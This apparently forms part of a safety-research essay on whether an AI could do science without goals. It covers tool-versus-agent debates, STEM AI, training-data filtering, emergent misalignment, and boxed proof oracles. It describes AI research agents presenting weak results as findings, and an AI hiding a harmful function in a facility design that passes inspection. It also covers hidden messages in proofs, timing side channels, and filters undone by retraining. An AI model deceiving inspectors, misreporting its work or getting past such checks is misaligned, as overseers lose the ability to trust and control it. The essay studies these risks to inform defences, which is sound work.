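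### Goals inside an answering machine

In the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Amodei suggested another way to separate discovery from agency. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, the subject came up when Steinhardt described a program that would translate an English question into logic, consult a large database and return an answer. He thought Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed about whether a program could understand English as well as a person without acquiring goals.

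Yudkowsky said that a "goal-free oracle" might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to develop than an AI that reliably served human values. Amodei asked why systems would be so inclined to have goals. Yudkowsky answered that powerful systems have points where they pick, from many available paths, the one that leads to a certain consequence.

Amodei then proposed that this kind of search could stay inside the system. The system might contain a process very like an agent, but at the top level it would only print an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to build such a thing, and that having goals at a low level but not at a high level made no sense to him. Amodei found it hard to imagine any system that didn't consider alternatives, score them and choose among them. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is whether a system scores options by their consequences.

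Yudkowsky seems too quick here, because "consequences" can mean two different things. A program looking for a proof may score each step by how likely it is to lead to a finished proof. It chooses steps for their consequences, but those consequences are only more lines of symbols. A planner that scored each step by how likely it was to get a proof published would consider editors and readers. Both do consequentialist planning, but the second plans over more of the world. Amodei came close to this distinction earlier in the conversation when he said the dangerous feature was a loop in which the AI's plans include how people will respond to what it tells them.

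He had also suggested giving the AI as little stored memory as possible between questions, to limit its scope for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that designs an aircraft wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the plane to fit. If the two designs work together, the AI has recomputed whatever it needs, and it would recompute any manipulation in the same way.

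Yudkowsky's figure of 50 years rested on his expectation that people would build advanced AI with the help of AI systems. He thought a system without goals could not help, because design requires design goals. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that programmers already had help from software such as proof assistants and compilers. The next decade gave each side some support. Language models trained only to predict text could answer questions on almost any subject, and building them did not first take 50 years of work on a theory of goal-free minds. But the models that now help engineers most are ones that companies trained further to carry out long jobs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives his current view that AIs behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective.

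### Why it helps to choose the data

Scientists decide what to look at, but the discussion so far has treated an AI as something that only receives a question and thinks. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that making such decisions gives agents a lasting advantage over tools of the kind Karnofsky proposed, even at purely intellectual work. Gwern's quick proof is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

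Choosing each test in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a drug kills the malaria parasite above some concentration between 0 and 1,000 units, and chemists want to find that threshold to within one unit. If they fix all their tests in advance, they need 999, one at each whole number between 0 and 1,000. If they choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. They then need only 10 tests, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 units to less than one. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to the precision required when they are fixed in advance, and in proportion to its logarithm when they are chosen one at a time.

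Gwern's other examples include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. It then became much stronger by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game had reached.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than the essay's title. Chemists could follow the halving rule without any model of the world beyond a list of concentrations. AlphaGo explored only positions on a Go board. Gwern's examples of actions also include a neural network's choices about which part of an image to process, how long to compute and which examples to study next. Good choices of this kind improve a system, but they change only numbers inside a computer. An AI could make all of them well without any preference about what happens outside the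 computer.

The argument becomes stronger when the choice is between experiments on real things. Suppose two hypotheses about how a drug works are equally likely, and an experiment points to the right one with probability p. The information it provides, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit would settle the matter completely.

| Experiment | Chance of pointing to the right hypothesis | Information |
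|---|---|---|
| Test the drug on parasites in a dish | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Test it on infected mice | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Infect people without telling them, then treat them | 99% | 0.92 bits |

An AI that ranks experiments only by how much information they yield will put an atrocity against patients first if that is the most informative experiment. Its score ignores harm to the patients, so this happens even if the AI doesn't want power or dislike people. Ranking experiments this way is consequentialist planning about the physical world, and it creates the same side-effect problem as any other task. The problem arises even if the AI only prints a list, although people can then refuse to run the experiment.

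Gwern doubted that people would keep reviewing such lists for long, because reviewing slows everything down. In chess teams that combined a person with a program, players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes. How much review slows research depends on the science. If a test on mice takes five days and approval takes half a day, removing the review shortens each round by only about 9%. If a simulation takes one minute and approval takes ten, removing the review makes the work eleven times faster. Fortunately, the pressure to let an AI run its own experiments is therefore weakest for experiments involving living things, which are among those where a bad choice does the most harm.

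### Could science be like chess?

People who expect a science AI to be safe often compare it to a chess program, which looks only for wins on a board. A science AI might search for good theories and designs in the same way. Its makers would reward it for outputs that meet scientific standards and make sure the reward never depended on the outputs' later effects. If the AI designed a fusion rocket, someone might well build it, but the AI would not have chosen the design to get it built.

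Supporters of this idea add that training should find such a solution by itself. Predicting the world's future and choosing outputs for their effects on it is a complicated way to answer a question whose answer doesn't depend on those effects. A chess network that used part of its capacity to model its own off-switch would have less left for chess, so training would tend to remove that modeling.

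Chess differs from most useful science in two ways that weaken the comparison. A program can check the rules of chess one move at a time, so designers can confine the search to legal moves. And knowing about anything other than the board doesn't help a player find the best move. In science, nobody can define a good cancer treatment without mentioning patients who are alive and well years later. A rocket design is bad if the metal would crack at a joint, so the designer has to think about what would happen after someone built it. People also judge research by how useful they expect it to be, so a system trained on their judgments learns about people and their purposes.

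One possible solution is to have the AI plan for an imaginary world. It would look for a rocket design that would fly if simulated engineers built it, and it would have no preference about whether real engineers ever did. The designers could leave politics out of the simulation, so the AI would have no reason to plan around a government that refused permission. A chess program treats chess this way, and the approach seems possible in principle for anything that people can simulate well.

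People can't yet simulate many of the things they most want to know about. Improving a simulation of a fusion rocket or a tumour takes experiments, and somebody has to choose them. A research AI is also most valuable when it can deal with obstacles its designers didn't foresee, which they also couldn't have built into the simulation. Adding detail to cover more surprises makes the simulation more like the real world, so a plan that works in the simulation is more likely to work in reality.

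An AI can know about the world without having goals for it, and sceptics sometimes infer goals from knowledge too quickly. An AI can represent a patient's recovery without preferring it, just as a weather model represents a hurricane without preferring that it reach land. If nothing in training rewards changes to the real world, knowledge alone does not explain why an AI would have preferences about it. Such preferences would most likely come from human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and from any training that rewards the AI for completing tasks.

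### Proof, theory and experiment

For mathematical proof, Yudkowsky conceded most of what defenders of a science-only AI want. In the September conversation, he and Ngo discussed a machine that would settle the ABC conjecture by practising against itself and memorising a great many fairly shallow patterns in proofs. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but would make up for this with a broad memory and deep search. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

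He did think that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove minor theorems on the way to major ones. A machine would need something to direct its search, and he suggested an outer program like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess and Go. He thought this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He expected that a superhuman system that wasn't an agent would be much easier to build for proving theorems than for other kinds of work. In 2013, he had said that nobody needs to care what produces a proof, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its container.

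This concession covers proofs that a machine can check, but not the choice of which theorems are worth proving, because that choice requires knowledge of mathematicians and what they care about. Yudkowsky also said that an AI trained only on mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as clever as a slow-witted person, but he was less comfortable with one at Einstein's level.

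Scientific theories are harder to separate from the world because they describe it. Ngo saw a continuum from physics equations that are almost pure mathematics to people moving around in bodies. He considered data from a particle collider a very different kind of experience from the view through a robot's camera. Yudkowsky replied that whether an AI must model itself to do science is a separate question from whether the AI people actually build would be so close to modelling itself that training could produce self-modelling by accident.

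Whether a theory has to include the AI itself depends on the science. A theory of last year's particle collisions can leave the AI out because it had no influence on them. A theory of financial markets in which AI systems trade has to include AI systems, as does any theory of how AI training works. Forecasting brings a further danger. Bostrom noted that an oracle could make its questions easier by changing the world to be more predictable. An AI scored on how well it forecasts an epidemic would benefit if everyone stayed at home. An AI scored on explaining last year's epidemic has no such incentive, because the data already exist. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to produce both explanations and forecasts without giving the system any stake in what happens.

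Experimentation is the part of discovery that best fits Yudkowsky's view, because choosing an experiment is a kind of planning. But much laboratory work consists of choosing from a list. If a robot can apply any of 10,000 known compounds to a dish of parasites under a fixed procedure, the list works like the legal moves in chess, and an AI could choose well without knowing anything about its surroundings. That no longer holds when progress requires a kind of experiment that nobody has listed. Tu Youyou's change to a lower-heat extraction, for example, would not have appeared on a list of plants to test. Designing a new instrument is even harder to reduce to a list, because it involves materials, suppliers and the habits of the people who will use it.

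### AlphaFold and AlphaProof

Specialised systems have already made or supported important discoveries. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. It does not choose experiments or take into account how its predictions will be used, and by any ordinary standard it pursues no goals in the world. It is also the best evidence that a problem can need less general reasoning than experts expected.

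In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold did only a small part of what inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky said that it lacked the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent or use them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find ever cleverer ways of using narrow systems, for example by training one to supply the data that another lacked. Yudkowsky answered that supplying data this way fails where real tests are expensive and simulation is impossible, because the system supplying the data would have to learn from the same missing data.

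AlphaFold's history supports Yudkowsky on this point. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. People had pursued the goals, chosen the proteins and paid for the equipment, and AlphaFold found the pattern in their results. A similar system for a field without such a collection would have nothing to learn from until somebody did the experiments. AlphaFold shows that an AI can do an important part of discovery without pursuing goals, but leaves open whether such an AI could do the rest.

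AlphaProof, from the same company, comes closer to carrying out the whole process of discovery because a proof checker can supply endless feedback. It combined a language model trained on mathematical text and code with the method behind AlphaZero, and it improved by attempting to prove or disprove millions of statements. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school-age mathematicians. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

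This is nearly the machine Yudkowsky had described three years earlier, which used learned patterns to recognise promising steps and an outer program to direct the search. It shows that an AI can do difficult mathematics while planning only over proofs. However, Olympiad problems have known solutions, and talented teenagers solve them in a few hours. They are much easier than conjectures that professionals have failed to resolve for decades.

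### Mathematics by general-purpose models

In the same conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected this to take some new techniques, but a smaller change than the one from chess programs to Go programs. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps less shallow than Go, and noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Yudkowsky would have been very surprised if keeping up with the furthest reaches of human mathematics were harder than inventing nanotechnology. Ngo also expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving and at many types of scientific research (Ngo and Yudkowsky, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, 2021).

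By 2026, AI had begun to settle open problems. GPT-6 Astra's proofs and disproofs of Erdős's conjectures passed a Lean checker, so they are almost certainly correct. These results support Ngo's view that machines would get far in mathematics before they were capable of everything else. It is much harder to assess whether "shallowly" is accurate, because GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

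In 2021, the two men had discussed a rough test for shallowness, which was to show a system an example slightly outside its training data and watch it fail. Open conjectures are outside the training data in the sense that nobody had written down their solutions, so a system that could only repeat stored proofs would have settled none of them. But a new proof may still combine familiar methods in a way nobody had tried. A system able to try thousands of combinations could find such a proof without any deep idea, so a correct proof doesn't show whether the system had one.

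Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty. He could imagine an AI that was a skilled scientist but "incredibly mentally shallow", having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He thought it more likely that a system writing correct scientific papers would have learned many shallow things that added up to something deep. If training on papers led it to produce credible new hypotheses, it would then probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe. Nobody has yet measured depth in this sense, so the new proofs do not show which possibility is correct.

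They do weaken one part of his argument. He asked why a system that could invent new sciences would fail to notice people, as though that ability would lead it to notice them. Today's general-purpose models learn about people before they can do advanced mathematics, because companies train them on human writing. Their knowledge of the world comes from the choice of training data and isn't evidence that mathematics leads to such knowledge.

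### Research without a fixed target

Much scientific work has neither a proof checker nor a collection of known answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they called shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

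The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They then tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both projects, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. Automated reviewers criticised the work in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

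These failures closely match Yudkowsky's list of deep steps. The agents were poor at abandoning an approach, recognizing when a question needed a different kind of evidence, and judging when they had answered it. They did well on the parts with a definite target, and Kirgis and colleagues mention other evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score. This fits the effort model, according to which open-ended research requires sustained pursuit of an aim.

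The agents' spending suggests that they did not pursue their goals relentlessly. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, although they could see the balance and had been encouraged to use it. They also stopped with hours left, and with papers that did not meet their own standard for success. An agent maximising its chance of an accepted paper would have kept working. These agents showed agency in that they planned, ran programs and revised their work for days, but they pursued the result too weakly to make good use of the resources they already had, let alone seek more. Better research agents might need to be more persistent, and companies may well train them to be.

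Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. The finding applies to the systems of mid-2026 and may not hold for newer models, which they planned to test.

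### Convenience and necessity

The Erdős results came from a general-purpose model, but they are better evidence about cost than about whether discovery requires a general mind. Companies would have good reasons to use general models for mathematics even if a specialised system could do just as well. A company can train one model on a huge amount of text and sell it to programmers, lawyers and mathematicians, while the developer of a specialised prover has to recover its costs from mathematics alone. There is also far more ordinary writing to train on than there are machine-readable proofs.

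To show that generality is necessary, researchers would have to spend comparable sums on specialised systems, give them the same conjectures, and find that they repeatedly fell short. AlphaProof shows that a fairly specialised system is enough for olympiad problems. How much further that approach can go is unknown, and a general model's success on harder problems doesn't show that a specialised system would fail at them.

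Some designs mix the two. In AlphaEvolve, which Kirgis and colleagues list among earlier experiments, a language model proposes changes to programs, while a separate process scores the results automatically and continues the search. The score depends only on how a program performs, so the outer search is as narrow as a chess program's, but the language model still has whatever knowledge of the world it has learned. Researchers don't know how much of that knowledge such a model needs to produce good mathematical ideas, and the most direct way to find out would be to train one without it.

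## Can an AI be kept to one science by limiting what it learns and what it may output?

The most direct way to keep an AI to science is to teach it nothing else. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called this STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems. They would also use transparency tools, methods for finding out what a neural network is computing, to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

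Hubinger drew the boundary of STEM AI between technical problems and people, not between science and engineering. He included engineering problems in the training and gave developing nanotechnology as an example of useful work. A STEM AI could design a refrigerated truck but not plan a vaccine campaign that depends on whom villagers trust.

### What an AI ignorant of people could not do

Hubinger's main reason for leaving people out was that an AI without detailed models of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking anyone. For the full case, he referred readers to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. They argued that researchers should put more work into safe AI that does not model what people want, approve of or think.

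Their first argument concerns inspection. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and its designs for several invented cities look good. Whether the real city should build its design depends partly on whether the AI knows what inspectors look for. Suppose half of its designs are good, and inspectors approve all the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 91% chance of being good. But if the AI submits only designs that it expects inspectors to approve, and its expectations are accurate, the bad designs pass too, and the chance that an approved design is good stays at 50%. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

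They also worried about programming mistakes. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences will use its knowledge of those preferences to frustrate them. Keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't make such mistakes less likely, but it rules out some of the worst results.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people would do less to prevent the Riemann scenario. To take over a data centre, an AI needs technical knowledge of computers and electricity, but it doesn't need to know why anyone would object. Hubinger accepted that the best possible STEM AIs would probably have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. He hoped that training would not produce such a system, and that this would be easier to prevent in a model that had never learned about people. If an AI did start taking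 over computers, its ignorance of people would at least make it bad at hiding this.

He also pointed out that a model that thinks only about permitted problems could still create another model that thinks about everything else. A request for a better learning algorithm might be enough to cause this. He suggested either preventing the model from searching internally for good options or making sure that any such search looked only a short way ahead. Both would be hard to check, and the first might make the model much worse at difficult problems.

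Keeping an AI ignorant of people also has a drawback for safety. Developers often correct an AI by rating its answers or its reasoning, and every rating contains information about the person who gave it, so they can't give much of this kind of correction to an AI that must not learn about people.

### How knowledge of people gets in

An AI trained only on scientific writing would still learn about people. A paper on malaria can include who dies of the disease, which foundation funded the work and why the researchers disagree with a rival laboratory. Physics textbooks include explanations of what students are likely to find confusing. Developers could remove the prose and keep only equations, molecular structures and tables of measurements, but that would leave much less training data. The remaining data would also reflect human interests. For example, biologists have worked out the shapes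 of many proteins because those proteins play a role in disease.

Training can also create pressure toward designs whose faults inspectors miss. When an AI produces a strange design, its developers usually change something and train it again. After many rounds, they have kept a version whose designs look sound to them but may still have faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was real, but weaker and less worrying than the pressure from an AI that models its inspectors directly.

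An AI can also learn about people from the questions it is asked. A request for a malaria drug that costs a few cents, keeps in a hot storeroom and is safe for small children describes the patients quite well. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them.

In a 2015 report, Drexler proposed a way to limit what an AI learns and remembers. People would start with an AI that was already very good at improving AI systems and have it write the shortest program that could still learn any subject. Because facts take up space, this program would contain very few of them. People would then teach each copy of the program one subject, using material they had checked, and could keep a record of everything it had learned. After each task, they would restore the copy to its saved state to keep it from piecing together a picture of the outside world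 from the questions it was asked. For research that builds on earlier results, Drexler would let a copy keep results such as theorems and circuit designs in a standard form.

His proposal relies on the fact that much knowledge cannot be worked out from first principles. An AI could not derive the Chinese word for water or the mass of the electron from mathematics alone. This argument is good for particular facts about people, such as their languages and governments, but weaker for general ideas, because mathematics includes game theory. An AI taught only mathematics could understand deception very well without knowing that anyone else exists.

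Drexler admitted that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much an AI could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. An experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows why. Researchers further trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no single document in the further training contained the answer. But it had learned about Paris in its original training, so it only had to work out which city fitted the distances. A model that had never read about France could have placed the city on a map but not named it.

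### What filtering has removed

Several groups have tested how well filtering a language model's training data keeps it ignorant of one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon, and measured knowledge of it with harmless questions on related topics. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words.

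Filtering out whole documents is crude, because a harmless document can contain a few informative lines. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at every fiftieth training step to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

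| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) | 6.9 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| What they removed | 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage | Individual tokens about medicine | Documents containing 20% of all tokens |
| Ability in the removed subject | At chance when the model saw no list of answers, better on multiple choice | Around chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Worse on medical texts and questions |
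| Ability in other subjects | No loss seen outside biology | No noticeable loss | Little change in general, some loss in biology |
| How lasting the effect was | It withstood further training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject | It was ten times as robust to retraining as a leading method of removing knowledge afterwards | 0.10 million tokens undid filtering alone, and 2.09 million undid filtering with suppression |

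These results are better than those of earlier attempts to make a finished model forget something, because a few hundred steps of further training could usually undo the forgetting. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one thirtieth.

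The figures in the last row are not comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict the next token of a medical paper as well as an unfiltered model. A model can get better at that partly by learning how such papers are phrased. Still, 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which is very little text to undo a filter that covered a fifth of the training data.

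Even 305 million tokens is less than one part in 1,800 of the text O'Brien and colleagues' models were first trained on, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers thought an attacker would have more trouble finding good material, since the collection they used, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. That may be a real obstacle for weapons biology, but it would not keep an AI ignorant of people, because writing about people is free and almost unlimited.

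A science-only AI would also need a much broader filter. These researchers removed only one subject, so their models still knew a lot about people, whereas STEM AI would exclude all but a few subjects. The experiments show that developers can leave out chosen facts using few resources, but they don't show that a model trained without information about people would still be good at science.

### Facts can return in a question

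Filtered models lack some facts about biology, but they can still read and reason from those facts when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested their models with and without a short passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives a general reason to expect this, similar to Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars. A general AI has no separate part for each subject, so developers can't set its ability subject by subject. They can remove the facts about a subject, but not the skill of reasoning about them.

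This makes it hard to keep an AI ignorant while it works as a scientist. Researchers would want it to search the literature, read their notes and discuss results with them, and it would learn about people from all of these. Resetting it after every task would limit what it retained, but it would still have the information during the task.

O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Treated models did poorly even when they were given the answer. But no defence the researchers tried survived an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage. They also tried training models on false biology, which did not clearly improve on filtering and often increased the filtered models' apparent knowledge.

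The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. The company could train the model without sensitive biology and let only trusted users connect it to a library of the missing papers. This would restrict people's access to dangerous knowledge, which is a different aim from keeping the AI itself narrow.

### Narrow training and broad behaviour

Another approach is to train a general model further on one subject, in the hope that it will become a specialist. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues suggests that such training can have unexpected effects outside that subject. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some asserted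 that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered that way. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in this version the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code itself was not the cause. The hostile model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code.

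Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They then tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training did not work. They succeeded only by penalising the model directly for changing its behaviour elsewhere, and they found that the broad change was easier to learn and more stable than the narrow one.

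OpenAI researchers studying the same effect traced much of it to a pattern inside the model that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. They could largely reverse the change by training the model on a few hundred examples of good answers, so good behaviour can also spread from narrow training.

All of these experiments used examples chosen to be harmful, so they don't suggest that training on correct chemistry would make a model hostile. They do show that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour outside that subject. The experiments also started from models that had learned from human writing, including its heroes and villains. A true STEM AI would have no such characters to imitate, which supports Hubinger's view, though nobody has tested this.

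O'Brien and colleagues offered a hypothesis for why filtering had worked for them but had given mixed results for groups that filtered out toxic writing. Precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory technique, come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, does not depend on precise facts, and a model may pick it up from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering is useful for keeping dangerous facts out of a model but may do little to prevent persistence in pursuing a goal, which is a tendency.

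### An AI that may only submit proofs

People can limit what an AI outputs without knowing what it has learned. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes an extreme version. An oracle in a shielded box receives a theorem written in a formal language and may output only a proof. The proof goes to a simple checking program in a sealed environment, and the oracle doesn't know the program's exact code. The checker prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof so that nobody reads it.

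Deleting the proof matters because a long proof could contain a hidden message. Most theorems can be proved in many valid ways, and an AI could choose among them to persuade a reader of something or to attack the reader's computer. The oracle has much less control over the verdict. If the checker is sound, the oracle cannot get a false theorem accepted and can only withhold a proof that it could have given. Over 100 theorems, it controls at most 100 binary digits, enough for about 12 characters of ordinary text. People would also have to release each verdict at a fixed time, so that the oracle couldn't send signals by answering quickly or slowly.

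Arbital objects that such an oracle may be too weak to matter. Nobody has described a plan that would save the world if people knew which theorems were provable. The oracle wouldn't stop others from building a more dangerous AI, and neither would declaring that everyone should build only proof oracles, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to develop only one kind of AI indefinitely. Arbital therefore treats it as an open problem to find a task that an AI this limited could do and that would help prevent a catastrophe.

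That standard is strict, and someone who wants only safe mathematics doesn't have to meet it. The oracle would be useful for software, because the claim that a program never does some forbidden thing can be written as a theorem. Engineers could confirm that the control program of an aircraft or a bank meets its specification, as long as they could write the specification correctly. Mathematicians would lose more, because they usually want a proof for the ideas in it, and a verdict of 0 would not even mean that the theorem was false.

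The single digit also limits only what the oracle can say on its own initiative. Users can extract much more by choosing their questions. Suppose the oracle can factor large numbers quickly, and a user wants to break an encryption key by finding one of its two 300-digit prime factors. The user could ask it to prove that the key has a prime factor below a certain number, then halve the range and ask again. About 1,000 verdicts would reveal the factor. The restriction doesn't control how people use true answers.

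Hubinger thought STEM AI might be extremely powerful, since cures for major illnesses and new manufacturing methods could be worth more than anything else AI produced. But it could not help align other AI systems, because its safety depends on keeping it from reasoning about people, including how to align an AI with them. It could therefore speed up the development of more dangerous systems without making them safer. He suggested using it on projects that might help with alignment, such as simulating a human brain in a computer, but was unsure whether that would work.

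### How far checking reaches

Most useful science produces something other than a formal proof. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Steinhardt called proofs "a very extreme end of the spectrum". He thought people could also use other outputs without understanding what had produced them, though perhaps not by simply accepting them. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about parts of a system that only inform beliefs, but more nervous about parts that directly produce plans of action, especially plans tested only in simulation.

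Formal proofs are the easiest outputs to check, because a program examines every step and leaves no untested cases. The main error the program can miss is a theorem that doesn't mean what people intended. For example, a proof that a drug pump never exceeds its maximum dose is no use if someone entered the wrong maximum.

People can compare an AI's predictions with what happens, and a wrong prediction does no harm if nobody has acted on it yet. But each comparison covers only one case. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below one in 1,000, people need about 3,000 tests without an error, and the result applies only to cases like those tested. Yudkowsky accepted guarantees of this kind when every trial came from the same source, but he did not trust them once conditions had changed. For example, a model that correctly predicts the shapes of natural proteins may fail on artificial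 ones.

A molecule is harder to check than a prediction, because testing it properly means giving it to people. Chemists can confirm its structure and see whether it kills the malaria parasite in a dish, but harm to patients may be rare or slow to appear. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance that even one is injured. Most trials are much smaller, so doctors discover many rare side effects only after a drug is on sale. But a molecule is small, has a fixed structure, and cannot behave differently when it is being tested.

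A designer could make a machine do something harmful under exactly one combination of settings, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. Suppose the machine has 40 switches or sensors, each either on or off. A computer that simulates a million combinations a second could try all of them, about a trillion, in less than two weeks. With 80 switches or sensors, the same computer would need about 38 billion years. Inspectors would instead have to understand the design, and a superhuman designer might produce one that no inspector could follow.

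This ranking only loosely matches the division between science and engineering. Proofs and predictions are mostly science, machines are engineering, and molecules fall in between. The ranking measures only whether an output does what people think it does, so a fully checked proof can still be dangerous to publish.

### The malaria facility

The participants in the 2013 conversation also considered a case in which people ask an AI for help against malaria. It designs a facility that would work, but the design has a second function that the people don't notice. The AI never has to leave its box, because those who build the facility carry out the hidden part of its plan.

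Amodei replied that people could inspect the consequences the AI had predicted. This answer is better than it may seem, because an AI that chose the design for its hidden function must have predicted what that function would do, so the prediction exists somewhere in the system. People could look at what the AI expected the world to be like in five years without having to understand every pipe and valve. A world under the control of a new machine should look very different from one with less malaria.

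The prediction is hard to get at. If people ask the AI for a summary, an AI that hid the function in the design can also leave it out of the summary. If they read the prediction directly from the AI's internal workings, they need transparency tools good enough to find it and translate it into terms they understand. STEM AI depends on the same tools. Even an honest forecast could be too long to read, since it might cover millions of possible events, and the inspectors would have to know which ones to ask about.

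Inspection would also miss harms that the AI had not predicted. A drug factory might release a chemical that bred resistant parasites in a nearby river because the designer had not modelled the river. That is an ordinary engineering failure, and someone else would have to study the design to catch it.

An AI that knew nothing about people would find it much harder to plan the hidden function, because it wouldn't know what inspectors tend to overlook. But it would be less useful for fighting malaria, since a good facility has to suit the people who run it and the patients who depend on it.

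### Many services instead of one scientist

Drexler's answer was to avoid having a single AI that understood the whole project. In his 2015 report, narrow specialist AIs would exchange results in technical formats, such as mathematical expressions and engineering specifications. A separate specialist would translate between them and the human users. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) expanded this into a general picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a task. Together the services could eventually do almost any kind of work, including developing new services, without any one of them being a general agent.

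For the malaria facility, one service might propose designs and a second might predict what each would produce. A third could look for other uses of the same equipment and be scored on whether it found any. People would compare the reports and choose a design. If each of three checking services missed a hidden function 10% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they tended to make the same mistakes, all three could miss it nearly 10% of the time. Drexler argued that people could readily prevent such systems from colluding, because collusion is fragile. The assumption that the services' mistakes are unrelated would be hard to defend if every service were a copy of one general-purpose model with different instructions.

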